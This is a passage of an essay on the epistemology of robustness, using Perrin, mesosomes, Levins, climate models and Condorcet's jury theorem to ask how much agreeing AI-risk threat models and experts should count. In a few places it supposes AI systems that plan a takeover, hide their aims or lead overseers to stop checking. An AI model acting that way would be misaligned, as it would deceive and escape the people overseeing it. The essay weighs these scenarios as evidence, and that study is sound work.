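So an even chance of repetition removes about four fifths of what the second argument would otherwise add.

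Stegenga and Menon warn against expecting too much of robustness arguments, which philosophers have used to conclude that unobservable things exist, even when the four conditions hold. The conditions guarantee only that two pieces of evidence together support the hypothesis more than either does alone, and in the example two arguments still leave a catastrophe less likely than not. The conditions are also hard to check, because a scientist would have to know how often both results would occur together if the hypothesis were false. This is even harder with arguments about AI, because nobody can count possible futures to work out that frequency.

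### When methods share a doubtful step

In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists thought they had found a new structure inside bacteria, which Fitz-James called the mesosome. He had preserved his bacteria in several ways and had seen mesosomes with both light and electron microscopes. He also thought he had seen them in living bacteria with a special stain, and he argued that this variety of evidence showed they were real. Other researchers purified mesosomes and, into the 1970s, tried to find out what they did. Most scientists now think that mesosomes are artefacts, partly because of newer methods of preserving bacteria. According to Stegenga and Menon, all of Fitz-James's evidence had relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples. Using a second kind of microscope could not protect against a fault introduced during that preparation.

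This is pseudorobustness, which is agreement that looks like independent confirmation but is not, for instance because the methods share a doubtful step. It can also happen when the conclusion is true. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty were studying a strange effect in the bacteria that cause pneumonia. When experimenters injected mice with dead virulent bacteria and live harmless ones, the live bacteria became virulent. Some substance was evidently passing between them, and most biologists expected it to be a protein. Avery and his colleagues had six kinds of evidence that it was DNA:

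- Its chemical composition was close to that of DNA.
- Enzymes that break down proteins and RNA had no effect on it.
- An enzyme that breaks down DNA inactivated it.
- It absorbed ultraviolet light as DNA does.
- It moved in an electric field as DNA does.
- It had the molecular weight of DNA.

Critics pointed out that all six tests used samples purified by the same method. The chemical tests could have missed up to 5% protein in the samples, and that protein might have caused the effect. The critics were right about the evidence, but biologists now accept that the substance was DNA. Similarly, a critic who shows that Ruth's and Omar's arguments share a doubtful step removes some of the support for the headline conclusion but gives no reason to think it false.

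Suppose 50 of 1,000 wells are contaminated, and two tests always detect contamination but each also gives a false alarm for 20% of clean wells. If the false alarms are independent, both tests go off for all 50 contaminated wells and for 38 of the 950 clean ones, so a well that sets off both tests has a 56.8% chance of being contaminated. Now suppose the tests share a step. Both use water from the same sample bottle, and 10% of bottles are dirty and set off both tests. Then 95 clean wells have a dirty bottle and another 34 set off both tests by chance, so the probability of contamination falls to 50/179, or 27.9%.

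If only one bottle in a thousand is dirty, the probability is about 56%, almost the same as if none were. So a shared assumption does no harm once it is well established. Stegenga and Menon give the example of two microscopes that both depend on wave optics. Physicists have confirmed wave optics so thoroughly that nobody needs to worry that it has produced the same error in both. Similarly, all threat models for AI assume that people will go on using computers, and that is no objection to them. But if they also share the assumption that AI will become far more capable than it is today, their agreement is weaker evidence, at least for a listener who doubts that assumption.

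A shared fault is easier to deal with if someone can find it. Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, describes two particle detectors that work on different physical principles but share the shielding that keeps out other particles. If other particles get through, both detectors will signal whether or not the particle of interest is there. The experimenters can discover this by keeping the particle of interest away from the detectors and counting how often both still signal. The laboratory could run the same check by filling its bottles with pure water. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to ask whether similar arguments were just as convincing about technologies that turned out to be safe.

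Staley also distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security, which is how well a claim about the evidence holds up if one of its assumptions fails. He compares a second test to spare material for a bridge, which an engineer can use to reinforce the existing pilings or to build more. A second test can likewise support the assumptions behind the first or serve as a back-up in case they are wrong. Omar's argument could be a back-up for someone who already accepts Ruth's, unless whatever refuted hers also undermined something his depends on.

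### Two clues that count against each other

Even ontically independent evidence can fail to add up. In a case that Stegenga and Menon call the La Jolla murder mystery, a detective has a list of suspects, half of them from the town of La Jolla. She finds a blond hair and some type A blood, both of which must be the murderer's. The tests for hair and blood have no important assumptions in common. Suppose there are 200 suspects:

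| | From La Jolla (100) | From elsewhere (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 60 | 40 |
| Type A blood | 60 | 40 |
| Both | 20 | 40 |

The hair or the blood alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20 of the 60 suspects who have both are from La Jolla, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. If the clues had been conditionally independent, 36 suspects from La Jolla and 16 from elsewhere would have had both, and the probability would have risen to 69%. A detective who multiplies the two likelihood ratios gets this 69% and wrongly favors La Jolla.

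In another of their examples, two drugs each help a patient, but together they form a lethal toxin. A doctor who hears only that the patient is on one of the drugs should be more hopeful, but a doctor who hears that the patient is on both should be alarmed. Stegenga and Menon admit that these cases are contrived and don't claim that they are common in science.

Could a pair of AI arguments behave like this? One argument might need AI that is very competent, because only a competent system could plan and carry out a takeover. Another might need AI that is unreliable, because the disaster would come from errors in systems that run something important. Imagine 400 possible futures, 100 of each kind, with these invented numbers of catastrophes:

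| | Reliable AI | Unreliable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less competent AI | 0 | 20 |
| Very competent AI | 20 | 4 |

Overall, 44 of the 400 futures contain a catastrophe, or 11%. Evidence that AI will be very competent raises this to 24 out of 200, or 12%, and so does evidence that it will be unreliable. But the two together lower it to 4%. The idea is that a competent but unreliable system would bungle its first attempts to gain power, and people would notice in time.

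So such a pair is possible, but the result depends entirely on the 4. Perhaps a very competent system would impress people so much that they put it in charge of power grids and weapons before they discovered its errors. If that made the number 40, the overall risk would be 20%, either piece of evidence would raise it to 30%, and both together would raise it to 40%. To know whether two arguments reinforce each other, we need to consider a world in which the premises of both are true, and most arguments for AI risk describe only their own. (Merely hearing both arguments is different from learning that both premises are true, since the listener still doesn't know which of the four kinds of future to expect.)

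### Does repeating the same test count?

Hudson makes the opposite complaint, that conditional independence is too easy to achieve. Suppose a type of experiment is right more often than chance, and one such experiment indicates that a claim is true. The experimenter repeats it the next day. Hudson argues that if the claim is true, the chance of a second positive result depends only on how reliable the experiment is, not on the first day's result. The two results are therefore conditionally independent, even though they differ only in date. By repeating the experiment often enough, the experimenter could raise the support for the claim as high as it can go. Hudson thinks this is absurd, because scientists can't get strong support so easily. If they could, they would also have no particular reason to use different methods.

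The wells can be used to test this objection.

Suppose the laboratory now has one brand of testing kit, and there is a 10% chance that a design fault makes every kit of that brand give an alarm on every test. Otherwise the kits work as before. The table gives the probability that a well is contaminated after one or more alarms and no negative results.

| Alarms | One brand, certainly sound | One brand, 10% chance of a fault | Different brands, each with its own 10% chance |
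|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 27.9% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 86.8% | 32.9% | 70.6% |
| Very many | close to 100% | 34.5% | close to 100% |

If the laboratory is certain that the brand is sound, Hudson is right that repetition alone can take the probability close to 100%. That result is no longer absurd, because only random false alarms could still mislead the laboratory, and repeating the test is a good way to rule them out. If there is some doubt about the brand, repetition can't raise the probability above 34.5%, because a faulty kit would also go off every time for a clean well. Two alarms from different brands are then stronger evidence than any number from the same brand.

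The objection fails because the repeated tests do not meet the fourth condition. With a 10% chance of a fault, a single test goes off for 28% of clean wells. If two tests of the same brand were conditionally independent, both would go off for 0.28 × 0.28 = 7.8% of clean wells, but in fact both go off for 13.6%. If the well is clean, the first alarm raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 36%, which makes a second alarm more likely. Hudson's argument considers only what happens if the claim is true, so it misses this. (If a faulty kit could also miss real contamination, the third condition would fail as well.)

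Hudson comes close to this answer. He says that repeated experiments have common causes unrelated to the truth of the claim, and he discusses a proposal by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann to take such causes into account. He objects that we then don't know whether the procedures are right more often than chance. This objection is fair, because the last column of the table assumes that each brand has a separate chance of a fault. If all the manufacturers bought the same bad chemical from one supplier, using different brands would be little better than using one. The laboratory can't learn from the four conditions whether this is so, and someone would have to check how the manufacturers make the kits.

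But Hudson goes too far when he also concludes that there is no advantage in using different procedures to get the same result. In the example, two alarms raise the probability of contamination to 40.2% if the kits are different brands, but only to 27.9% if they are the same brand. His claim that the quality of a procedure matters is better supported. One alarm from a kit that gave false alarms for only 5% of clean wells would raise the probability to 51.3%, which is more than two alarms from different ordinary brands would. Likewise, one careful argument for AI risk could be worth more than two weak ones from different threat models.

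When several people restate the argument that AI systems will seek power, each with new examples, they may show that the original version did not depend on a mistake in reasoning, but they do much less to show that its premises are true. An argument from different premises can add more support for the conclusion that AI is risky, if the two sets of premises don't share a fault.

Hudson would prefer scientists to use different procedures to establish different things. If one test shows that an object tastes sweet, another that it is white inside and a third that it is crunchy, we can conclude that it is probably an apple. Similarly, one experiment might find that AI systems hide their aims, and another that the people who supervise them stop checking. These findings would support different parts of Ruth's threat model. But they wouldn't settle how much it should count that Omar and Lena agree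 with her about the danger, since they doubt that threat model.

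## When models that share assumptions agree

Ruth and Omar each reason from assumptions about how AI will develop to a conclusion. They have nothing comparable to the grains Perrin counted under a microscope. Most threat models are derived this way, so agreement between them is more like agreement between theoretical models than between measurements.

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, contrasts models with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person on them probably weighs 300 pounds, because her weight causes the readings and unrelated faults are very unlikely to produce the same wrong number. But the truth of a conclusion doesn't cause a model to reach it in this way. If several models with different false assumptions reach the same conclusion, their agreement is therefore puzzling even when the conclusion is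 true.

A future catastrophe can't cause anything in Ruth's argument either. Her argument can still be evidence, but only if some present fact makes a catastrophe more likely and also makes a good argument for one easier to find.

### Levins and the independent lies

The biologist Richard Levins thought that agreement between models could still be valuable. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he explains that a faithful model of living populations might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and they can't always tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed using several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection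 of independent lies", meaning that the results don't depend much on how each model simplifies.

One of his examples is the claim that species evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. Suppose a plant leaves 1.8 offspring in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry one. Over one wet year and one dry year, its numbers multiply by 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, so it soon dies out. A plant that leaves one offspring every year has the same average but survives.

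Levins reached the claim with three models. The first, in its basic form, has only two kinds of environment. The second has a continuous range of them, and being suited to one does not help in any other. Neither model includes inheritance, so Levins added a third with a single gene that comes in two versions.

Levins also describes a case where two models agree but he doesn't trust the result. Two different sets of equations imply that species that multiply faster have smaller average populations. He found that both imply this for the same reason: in the equations, a species that multiplies faster also crashes faster when it becomes too numerous. Nobody had intended to assume this, and it may not be true in nature.

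Adding extra predators can also reverse the result. In the simpler model, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), where K is the largest population the environment can support, r is the growth rate and p is the rate at which the extra predators remove animals. If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, a species with a growth rate of 0.2 settles at 500, and one with a growth rate of 0.5 settles at 800.

### Can models confirm anything without data?

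The best-known criticism of Levins was published by Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober in 1993 and is set out in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010). If we know one of the models is true, anything that all of them imply is also true. But usually we know they are all false, or we don't know whether any of them is true. Agreement may then reflect only what the models have in common, and it is unclear why that should count as evidence about the world. Orzack and Sober added that if every model under test implies a result, data that favour one model over another do not test that result.

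In *Robustness analysis*, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) use Thomas Schelling's model of segregation to illustrate the problem. Schelling placed members of two groups at random on a checkerboard and let them move. Even when each member was content as long as a third of its neighbours were from its own group, the groups ended up in separate neighbourhoods. Suppose a modeller varies how far the members can see and gets the same result at every distance. She learns something about a real city from this only if she has reason to believe that one of her models could be correct for that city. If they all misrepresent how people choose where to live, trying every distance doesn't help.

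The philosopher Michael Weisberg replied that agreement between models identifies the conditional claim that if the shared assumption holds, then, other things being equal, so does the result. In a passage that Harris quotes, he says that agreement does not confirm this claim. The confirmation comes from whatever evidence justifies using this kind of model. He calls this low-level confirmation. Harris finds the notion unclear, but Weisberg at least doesn't claim that agreement can replace data.

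His main example concerns predators and prey. Suppose a farmer has aphids, and ladybirds that eat them, and she sprays a poison that kills both. The standard equations, which Harris also uses, are:

change in prey = rV − aVP

change in predators = baVP − mP

Here V is the number of prey, P is the number of predators, r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is how often predators catch prey, and b is how efficiently predators turn prey into offspring. In the long run V averages m/(ab) and P averages r/a. The poison raises m and lowers r, so the farmer ends up with more aphids and fewer ladybirds.

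These equations assume that the aphids never run out of food and that the ladybirds are never full. Both assumptions are false, so a modeller might replace them. The table uses invented numbers, starting with r = 0.5, m = 0.2, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, and the poison kills both species at an extra rate of 0.1. In the last row, each ladybird catches 0.01V/(1 + 0.001V) aphids instead of 0.01V.

| Model | Aphids before and after spraying | Ladybirds before and after spraying |
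|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food, and ladybirds are never full | 200, 300 | 50, 40 |
| The farm can feed at most 1,000 aphids | 200, 300 | 40, 25 |
| The same limit, and ladybirds can get full | 250, 429 | 47, 27 |

All three models predict that spraying makes the aphid problem worse, and all three assume that the ladybirds depend on the aphids for food. If the ladybirds on this farm mostly eat something else, the models don't apply. The farmer has to check what they eat in the field, because a fourth model with the same assumption wouldn't help her find out.

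### What a second derivation adds

Kuorikoski and colleagues think that Orzack and Sober went wrong by treating each model as simply true or false. Every model contains some false assumptions, but parts of it can still be true. They distinguish substantial assumptions, which describe the causes that the modeller cares about, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. (A model may also leave out a factor on purpose, in order to study the others without it.)

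Their example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. Its substantial assumptions are that large-scale production is cheaper, that competition is imperfect, that transporting goods costs money, and that some workers can move while others can't. It also assumes that a fixed fraction of each shipment melts away like an iceberg, so that Krugman didn't have to model a transport industry. Other economists later replaced the iceberg assumption and the formula for consumers' preferences, and reached the same main conclusion, that industry gathers in one region when transport is cheap, large-scale production saves a lot, and firms have strong market power.

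The gain in confidence comes about as follows. Call the core assumptions C, the result R and the first set of simplifications T₁.

1. A modeller derives R from C and T₁. She doesn't know whether R depends on C or on something false in T₁.
2. She replaces T₁ with different simplifications, T₂, keeps C and derives R again.
3. She now knows that T₁ was not necessary, so it is more likely that R depends on C.
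4. She therefore becomes more confident in "if C, then R". If she already has reason to believe C, she also becomes more confident in R.

These steps give her no new reason to believe that C is true. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that agreement between the models would have no epistemic value if the substantial assumptions had no empirical merit.

Suppose that after the first derivation the modeller thinks there is a 50% chance that C leads to R without T₁. If it does, every further model with C will give R. If it doesn't, each further model has a 20% chance of giving R because of its own simplifications. The last two columns show the probability that C is true and leads to R, for someone who gives C a probability of 30% and someone who gives it 90%.

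| Models that give R | "If C, then R" | C and R, if C is 30% likely | C and R, if C is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15% | 45% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 96.2% | 28.8% | 86.5% |
| Very many | close to 100% | close to 30% | close to 90% |

After three models, the two people are almost certain of the same conditional claim, but they disagree about R more than they did at the start. Only evidence about C could narrow the gap.

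A result that fails when an assumption changes can also be informative. When economists added the cost of transporting farm goods to models like Krugman's, industry no longer gathered in one region if that cost was high and manufactured goods were cheap to transport. They concluded that the cost of transporting farm goods, which the original model left out, affects where factories go.

### Do the simplifications fail independently?

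The table assumes that the simplifications in different models don't all cause the same error. Kuorikoski and colleagues express this as a condition much like conditional independence. Given that R is true, whether one model gives R should not change the probability that another does.

Harris argues that models with a shared core can't meet this condition. Suppose the farmer already knows that spraying increases aphids but not why. If she learns that the first model predicts this, she'll expect a second model with the same core to predict it too. Bathroom scales can meet the condition, as the newspaper and radio reports of the baseball game did.

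Harris then considers a weaker condition, that we already know R depends on C in the real world. Before seeing either result, the farmer would already expect both models to predict more aphids, so she would learn less about the second result from the first. But Harris thinks this condition usually fails too, because models tend to share simplifications as well as their core.

This second problem changes the numbers considerably. Suppose that after the first derivation there is a 50% chance that R comes from C, a 20% chance that it comes from a false simplification that every model uses, and a 30% chance that it comes from one that only the first model uses. If a second model agrees, the ratio of these chances becomes 50:20:6, and the probability that R comes from C rises to 65.8%, compared with 83.3% in the table. Agreement from more models, however many, couldn't raise it above 50/70, or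 71.4%.

*Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to Harris, accepts that the original condition fails but argues that a small gain in confidence doesn't require it. The farmer expects the second model to agree because it has the same core, so she has already started to think that the core is responsible for the result. If she had also suspected that the first model's simplifications were responsible, the second derivation rules that out. High confidence is much harder to justify, because every assumption in the models must be either true or shown to be unnecessary.

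The reply seems right about both. In the last example the second model raises the probability from 50% to 65.8%, but further models can't remove the doubt about the simplification they all share. Harris's objection therefore refutes the claim that agreement between such models works like agreement between scales, but not the weaker claim that it can rule out particular mistakes.

### Twenty climate models

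Climate scientists face this problem with much more complicated models. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, gives the example of clouds, which have a large effect on how much of the sun's energy the Earth keeps. Clouds are too small for current models to represent directly, because the models typically divide the world into cells 50 to 100 kilometres across. Modellers therefore estimate the effect of clouds in each cell with simplified equations, but disagree about which equations to use. Since they can't tell which model is best, they usually look at the results of several. Harris quotes the philosopher Wendy Parker, who says that "the intuition persists" that agreement between models should increase confidence, although it is not at all clear how to interpret their combined results.

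Twenty climate models can be worth far fewer than twenty independent ones. The usual way to express this is as an effective number. Suppose that the models' errors are all of similar size, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging n models then reduces the error as much as averaging this many unrelated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

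Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between models' errors is 0.2. Twenty models are then worth about 4.2 independent ones, and no number of models could be worth more than five. If the correlation is 0.5, twenty are worth 1.9 and the limit is two. Climate modellers can compare the errors their models make about the past, but nobody can do that for threat models, because the catastrophe they describe has never happened.

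A single number can also fail to show which differences between models matter. Harris points out that two models could be similar in most respects but treat clouds very differently, while two others could differ in many ways that hardly affect the result. The first pair might then cover more of the real uncertainty. Similarly, two threat models could differ about which company builds the system, which country it is in and what weapon it uses, but still rely on the same doubtful claim about what AI systems will want.

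Parker judges a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, and a model can be adequate even if it is wrong in many other ways. If we have good reason to think that at least one model in a group is adequate for the question, their agreement can be informative even though the models contradict one another. Harris explains this with a murder investigation. Exactly one person in a room saw the murder, and the others can only guess or lie. If everyone names the same suspect without colluding, the detective should believe them, even though only one of them knows who did it.

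Suppose there are ten people in the room and five equally likely suspects. One of the ten saw the murder and tells the truth, and each of the others names a suspect at random. If the first person names a certain suspect, the probability that he did it rises from 20% to 28%. It reaches 60% after five people have named him and 100% after all ten have. But if there is only an even chance that anyone in the room saw the murder, all ten naming him raises the probability to just 60%. So the detective needs to know whether there was a witness. Similarly, anyone relying on a group of climate models needs reasons to think that at least one of them is adequate, and the models' agreement can't supply all of those reasons.

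### Ruling out rival explanations

Some philosophers think independence is the wrong thing to look for. Schupbach (2015), in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, argues that definitions based on it fail to capture the kind of variety that makes agreement valuable, and briefly outlines an alternative based on elimination. In his later version, as Harris (2025) describes it, a new method adds support when it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier results.

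Schupbach's example is the movement of suspended grains, which Perrin later studied. The botanist Robert Brown saw it in pollen grains in 1827. Molecules could have been pushing the grains around, but pollen comes from living things, so a sexual drive in the pollen might have explained the movement equally well. Looking at more pollen wouldn't help anyone choose between these explanations, but looking at inorganic grains would, because they should stay still if a sexual drive is responsible. Inorganic grains moved too, as they should if molecules are responsible.

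Suppose someone gave the sexual drive a probability of 60%, currents in the water 30% and molecules 10%. The movement of inorganic grains rules out the sexual drive, so the probability of currents rises to 75% and that of molecules to 25%. This result supports molecules, but it also supports every other explanation that predicted it.

This account seems to suit models well, because a modeller often wants to know whether a particular simplification produced her result. Harris discusses an example from Eric Winsberg, a philosopher who applies Schupbach's account to climate science. A model implies that the Earth will eventually warm by more than 2°C if the amount of carbon dioxide doubles. This might be true, or it might be a side effect of how the model represents clouds. If a second model with different cloud equations gives the same answer, Winsberg would say this helps rule out the first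 model's treatment of clouds as the explanation.

In the same paper, Harris doubts that the account extends to cases like this. The fact that the Earth will warm by more than 2°C can't explain why a model says so. The explanation must also say that the model is adequate, and not just by luck. To explain why both models agree, it must say this about both of them, although their cloud equations contradict each other. Harris considers three people who might hear about the agreement:

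- One thinks that the choice of cloud equations matters, so at most one model can be adequate. She can't explain the agreement by saying that both are.
- Another thinks that the choice makes no difference. He expected the second model to agree whether or not the first was right, so its agreement rules out nothing.
- A third doesn't know whether the choice matters. Harris argues that since the account fails for the other two, it fails for this person as well.

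Harris is right about the first two people, but her argument about the third doesn't work. Someone who is unsure can think it possible that both models are adequate, or that the first model's cloud equations produced its result. Those two explanations lead to different predictions about the second model, as Schupbach's account requires. Suppose she gives the first explanation 40%, the second 40%, and a fault that both models share 20%. If the second model agrees, that rules out the cloud equations. The probability that both models are adequate then rises from 40% to 67% (40/60), and the probability of a shared fault rises from 20% to 33%. Harris thinks that climate scientists are often in this person's position, so Schupbach's account may cover more cases than she allows.

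Real climate models differ in many ways at once. Ryan O'Loughlin, whose work Harris discusses, argues that scientists therefore can't use them to eliminate rival explanations one at a time. Threat models have the same problem. Ruth and Omar disagree about how fast AI will improve, how many systems will matter and whether people will hand over power willingly.

### A sudden jump and gradual progress

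Ruth assumes a sudden jump in AI capability, while Omar assumes gradual progress. But both assume that AI will become far more capable than it is today and that it will pursue something other than what people want.

These two shared premises are the core, C, and speed is the assumption that varies. If both arguments work, the conclusion doesn't require a sudden jump. Showing that progress will be gradual would then refute Ruth's argument, but not the claim that if AI has the two shared features, it leads to catastrophe.

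This case is better in one respect than the examples from biology and economics. Modellers can rarely try every possible simplification, but if AI does become far more capable, it must do so either suddenly or gradually (with some cases in between). So if the core leads to catastrophe in both cases, that conclusion doesn't depend on the speed. But both arguments have to work, which is demanding because each relies heavily on its assumption about speed. Ruth needs the jump to explain why people have no time to correct the system, and Omar needs gradual progress to explain why they become dependent on it. Someone who thinks slow progress would give people time to find and fix problems will reject Omar's argument, and for that person the danger still depends on a sudden jump.

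Ruth and Omar are like witnesses in the murder investigation. They can't both be right about the future, so both being right can't be why they agree. One of them is probably about right on the speed of progress, but that doesn't make either of them reliable. Omar could be right that progress will be gradual and still be wrong about what happens next.

Their agreement also can't show that the shared premises are true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that both premises are true. After hearing Ruth, she thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe if they are, so her estimate of the risk from this source is 10%. Omar then persuades her that speed matters less than she thought, and she raises the 50% to 80%, which brings her estimate to 16%. It can't go above 20%, however many arguments she hears that assume the same premises.

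On Schupbach's account, Omar's argument helps this listener by removing her suspicion that Ruth's conclusion depends on a sudden jump. A second argument that assumed a jump could not have done this. But she should also become more suspicious of the premises that Ruth and Omar share, as in the climate example. To find out whether the conclusion depends on AI pursuing something that people don't want, she needs an argument that doesn't use that premise. Lena's argument doesn't, because it is about a system that obeys the wrong people. But it still requires a system that can design a weapon that kills billions, so it doesn't test the assumption that AI will become far more capable than it is today.

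## When people who may have influenced one another agree

Most people who hear that Ruth, Omar and Lena are all worried about AI can't check their arguments, but they can count who is worried and who isn't, and ask how good each person's judgement is. The mathematics of such counts began with a theorem about voting that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2011) credit Laplace with the first formal proof, in 1812.

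The theorem concerns a group that votes on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. It assumes that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that the voters are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and the probability that it is right approaches 100% as the group grows.

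Suppose three independent judges are each right 60% of the time. All three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the majority is right in 64.8%. With 11 judges the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

These figures apply before anyone has counted the votes. After the count, only the margin between yes and no votes matters. For someone who starts at 50%, each yes vote multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each no vote divides them by 1.5. Three judges who all vote yes raise the probability to 77.1%, but a vote of 51 to 50 raises it only to 60%, the same as a single yes vote. A list of people who think AI is dangerous, such as the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many equally well-informed people disagree.

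### Questions that mislead everyone

Real voters read the same newspapers and listen to the same experts, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) call the independence assumption in Condorcet's jury theorem "notoriously violated" and blame it for the theorem's implausible conclusion that very large crowds are infallible.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution is to require independence only once we have fixed the common causes, meaning everything that influences all the voters, such as shared evidence. Suppose that for 80% of questions the shared evidence is good, and each voter has a 70% chance of being right. For the other 20% it is misleading, and each voter has a 30% chance. Once we know which kind of question it is, the voters' mistakes are independent. Overall, a single voter is right 62% of the time and a majority of three is right 67% of the time. But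 no majority, however large, is right more than 80% of the time, because a large group is almost certain to be wrong when the shared evidence is misleading. Their summary is that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

Larger groups already do worse on the misleading questions, where a single voter is right 30% of the time and a majority of three only 21.6%. If enough questions are misleading, larger groups also do worse overall. Suppose that 40% of questions are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the rest are slightly misleading, so that each voter has a 40% chance of being right.

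| Mix of questions | One voter | Majority of three | Very large majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% good evidence, 20% misleading | 62% | 67.0% | 80% |
| 40% easy, 60% slightly misleading | 64% | 61.1% | 40% |

Dietrich and Spiekermann exclude the second mix by assuming that questions that help voters to a given degree are more common than questions that mislead them to the same degree. This may be reasonable for questions in general, but we can't infer from it which kind of question AI risk is. Many people who worry about AI risk have read the same books and essays. In the first mix, someone who starts at 50% and learns that a huge majority says yes should move to 80% and no higher, because there is still a 20% chance that whatever they all read misled them.

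### Two people at 60%

Ruth and Omar have probabilities in mind, so taking a vote would lose information. Suppose two people both start at 50%, look at some evidence, and arrive at 60%. What probability should a third person assign if she trusts them both and has no evidence of her own? The obvious answer is the average, 60%.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, argue that the answer can be higher than either person's figure, which they call synergy. Each person's evidence moved the odds from 1:1 to 3:2, so it had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the two had separate, conditionally independent evidence, the third person can multiply the ratios and get odds of 9:4, or 69%. If both looked at the same evidence, it counts once, and she should stay at 60%. Easwaran and colleagues argue that synergy is a strength of their rules, though they admit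 it may look like a defect, and that rules which can't produce it are worse for that reason. This seems right when the evidence is separate, because an average could never exceed 60%, even if a thousand people had each found something new.

The third person needs to know where the two people started, but she doesn't need to hear their evidence. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), for opinions about objective chances the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. Suppose two researchers with separate evidence both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%. If both started at 2%, each had a reason to raise their estimate, and together their evidence justifies 37.7%. If both started at 30%, each had a reason to lower it, and together their evidence justifies 2.8%. A survey of only their current estimates would record 10% for both researchers in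 either case.

### When a second believer adds nothing

To work out what a second person's agreement adds, we need to know how likely it was given what the first person believed. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. For a hypothesis H, the likelihood ratio of a follower's agreement is:

P(follower believes H | guru believes H, and H is true) / P(follower believes H | guru believes H, and H is false)

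A slavish follower is certain to agree with the guru whether H is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. Goldman points out that the same is true of someone who goes along with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, if the percentage doesn't depend on whether H is true. He calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

A follower's reliability doesn't make their agreement additional evidence. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes Dawn, who asks three friends for the answer to a logic problem and goes with the majority. If each friend works alone and is right five times out of six, Dawn is right 92.6% of the time, more often than any of them. But someone who already knows the friends' answers learns nothing from hers. Similarly, a journalist who asks three AI researchers whether to worry, and reports what most of them think, may be well worth reading but shouldn't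 count as a fourth opinion.

Goldman describes two ways a second believer can add support for a belief. She may have reached it by a completely different route, like a second eyewitness. Or she may have heard the first person's reasons, thought of objections he had missed, and found answers to them. In both cases she might have noticed if the belief were false. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we should assume that one expert's opinion has no bearing on another's. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by some third expert, even when neither has influenced the other.

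Jennifer Lackey, whose argument Barnett sets out, thinks we don't need a special rule for dependent beliefs. Suppose a student cheating in a logic exam sees that Anna has one answer and that Beth and Chad have another, but also saw Chad copy from Beth. If Chad checked Beth's answer, or at least made sure that she was good at logic, his agreement adds something. If he copied blindly, he was irrational, and we have reason to ignore him whether or not his answer depends on anyone else's. *When experts disagree* (2006) also argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing.

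Barnett answers with a case in which nobody copies or is irrational. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by how it struts, and Dawn judges it by how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that a certain chicken is female, and the millions all say it is male. An onlooker should put the chance that it is male at 50%, since one method is wrong here and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. The millions count as one because anybody could have predicted that they would agree. On Barnett's account, a second opinion adds nothing to a first if, given the first, we could have been certain of the second before hearing it.

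This also explains what Lackey gets right. If Chad sometimes corrects the answers he copies from Beth, we can't be sure he will agree with her. Suppose Beth is right on 10 out of 12 questions, and Chad corrects one of her two mistakes. They agree on 11 questions, and 10 of those answers are right.

| How Chad reaches the same answer as Beth | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|
| He copies her blindly | 83.3% |
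| He copies her but corrects half of her mistakes | 90.9% |
| He works independently and is as reliable as she is | 96.2% |
| He is as reliable as she is, and they never make the same mistake | 100% |

The last row also comes from Barnett. If two people have complementary skills, or like to contradict each other, their agreement can be worth more than that of two independent people. So Omar's agreement with Ruth counts for more if he usually finds fault with what she says.

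Lackey and Barnett disagree more about whether to call a person who checks "dependent" than about cases. Another of Barnett's examples shows that predictability alone is not a complete test. Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes down the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not, but anyone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six. For his answer to add evidence, he would have to be more likely to disagree with Beth when she is wrong than when she is right. Goldman's ratio includes this requirement, so it is the better test of how much a second opinion adds.

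### Asking one source twice

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found that, if we don't know how reliable our sources are, we should sometimes prefer two reports from the same source to one report from each of two sources. Most people would choose the two sources.

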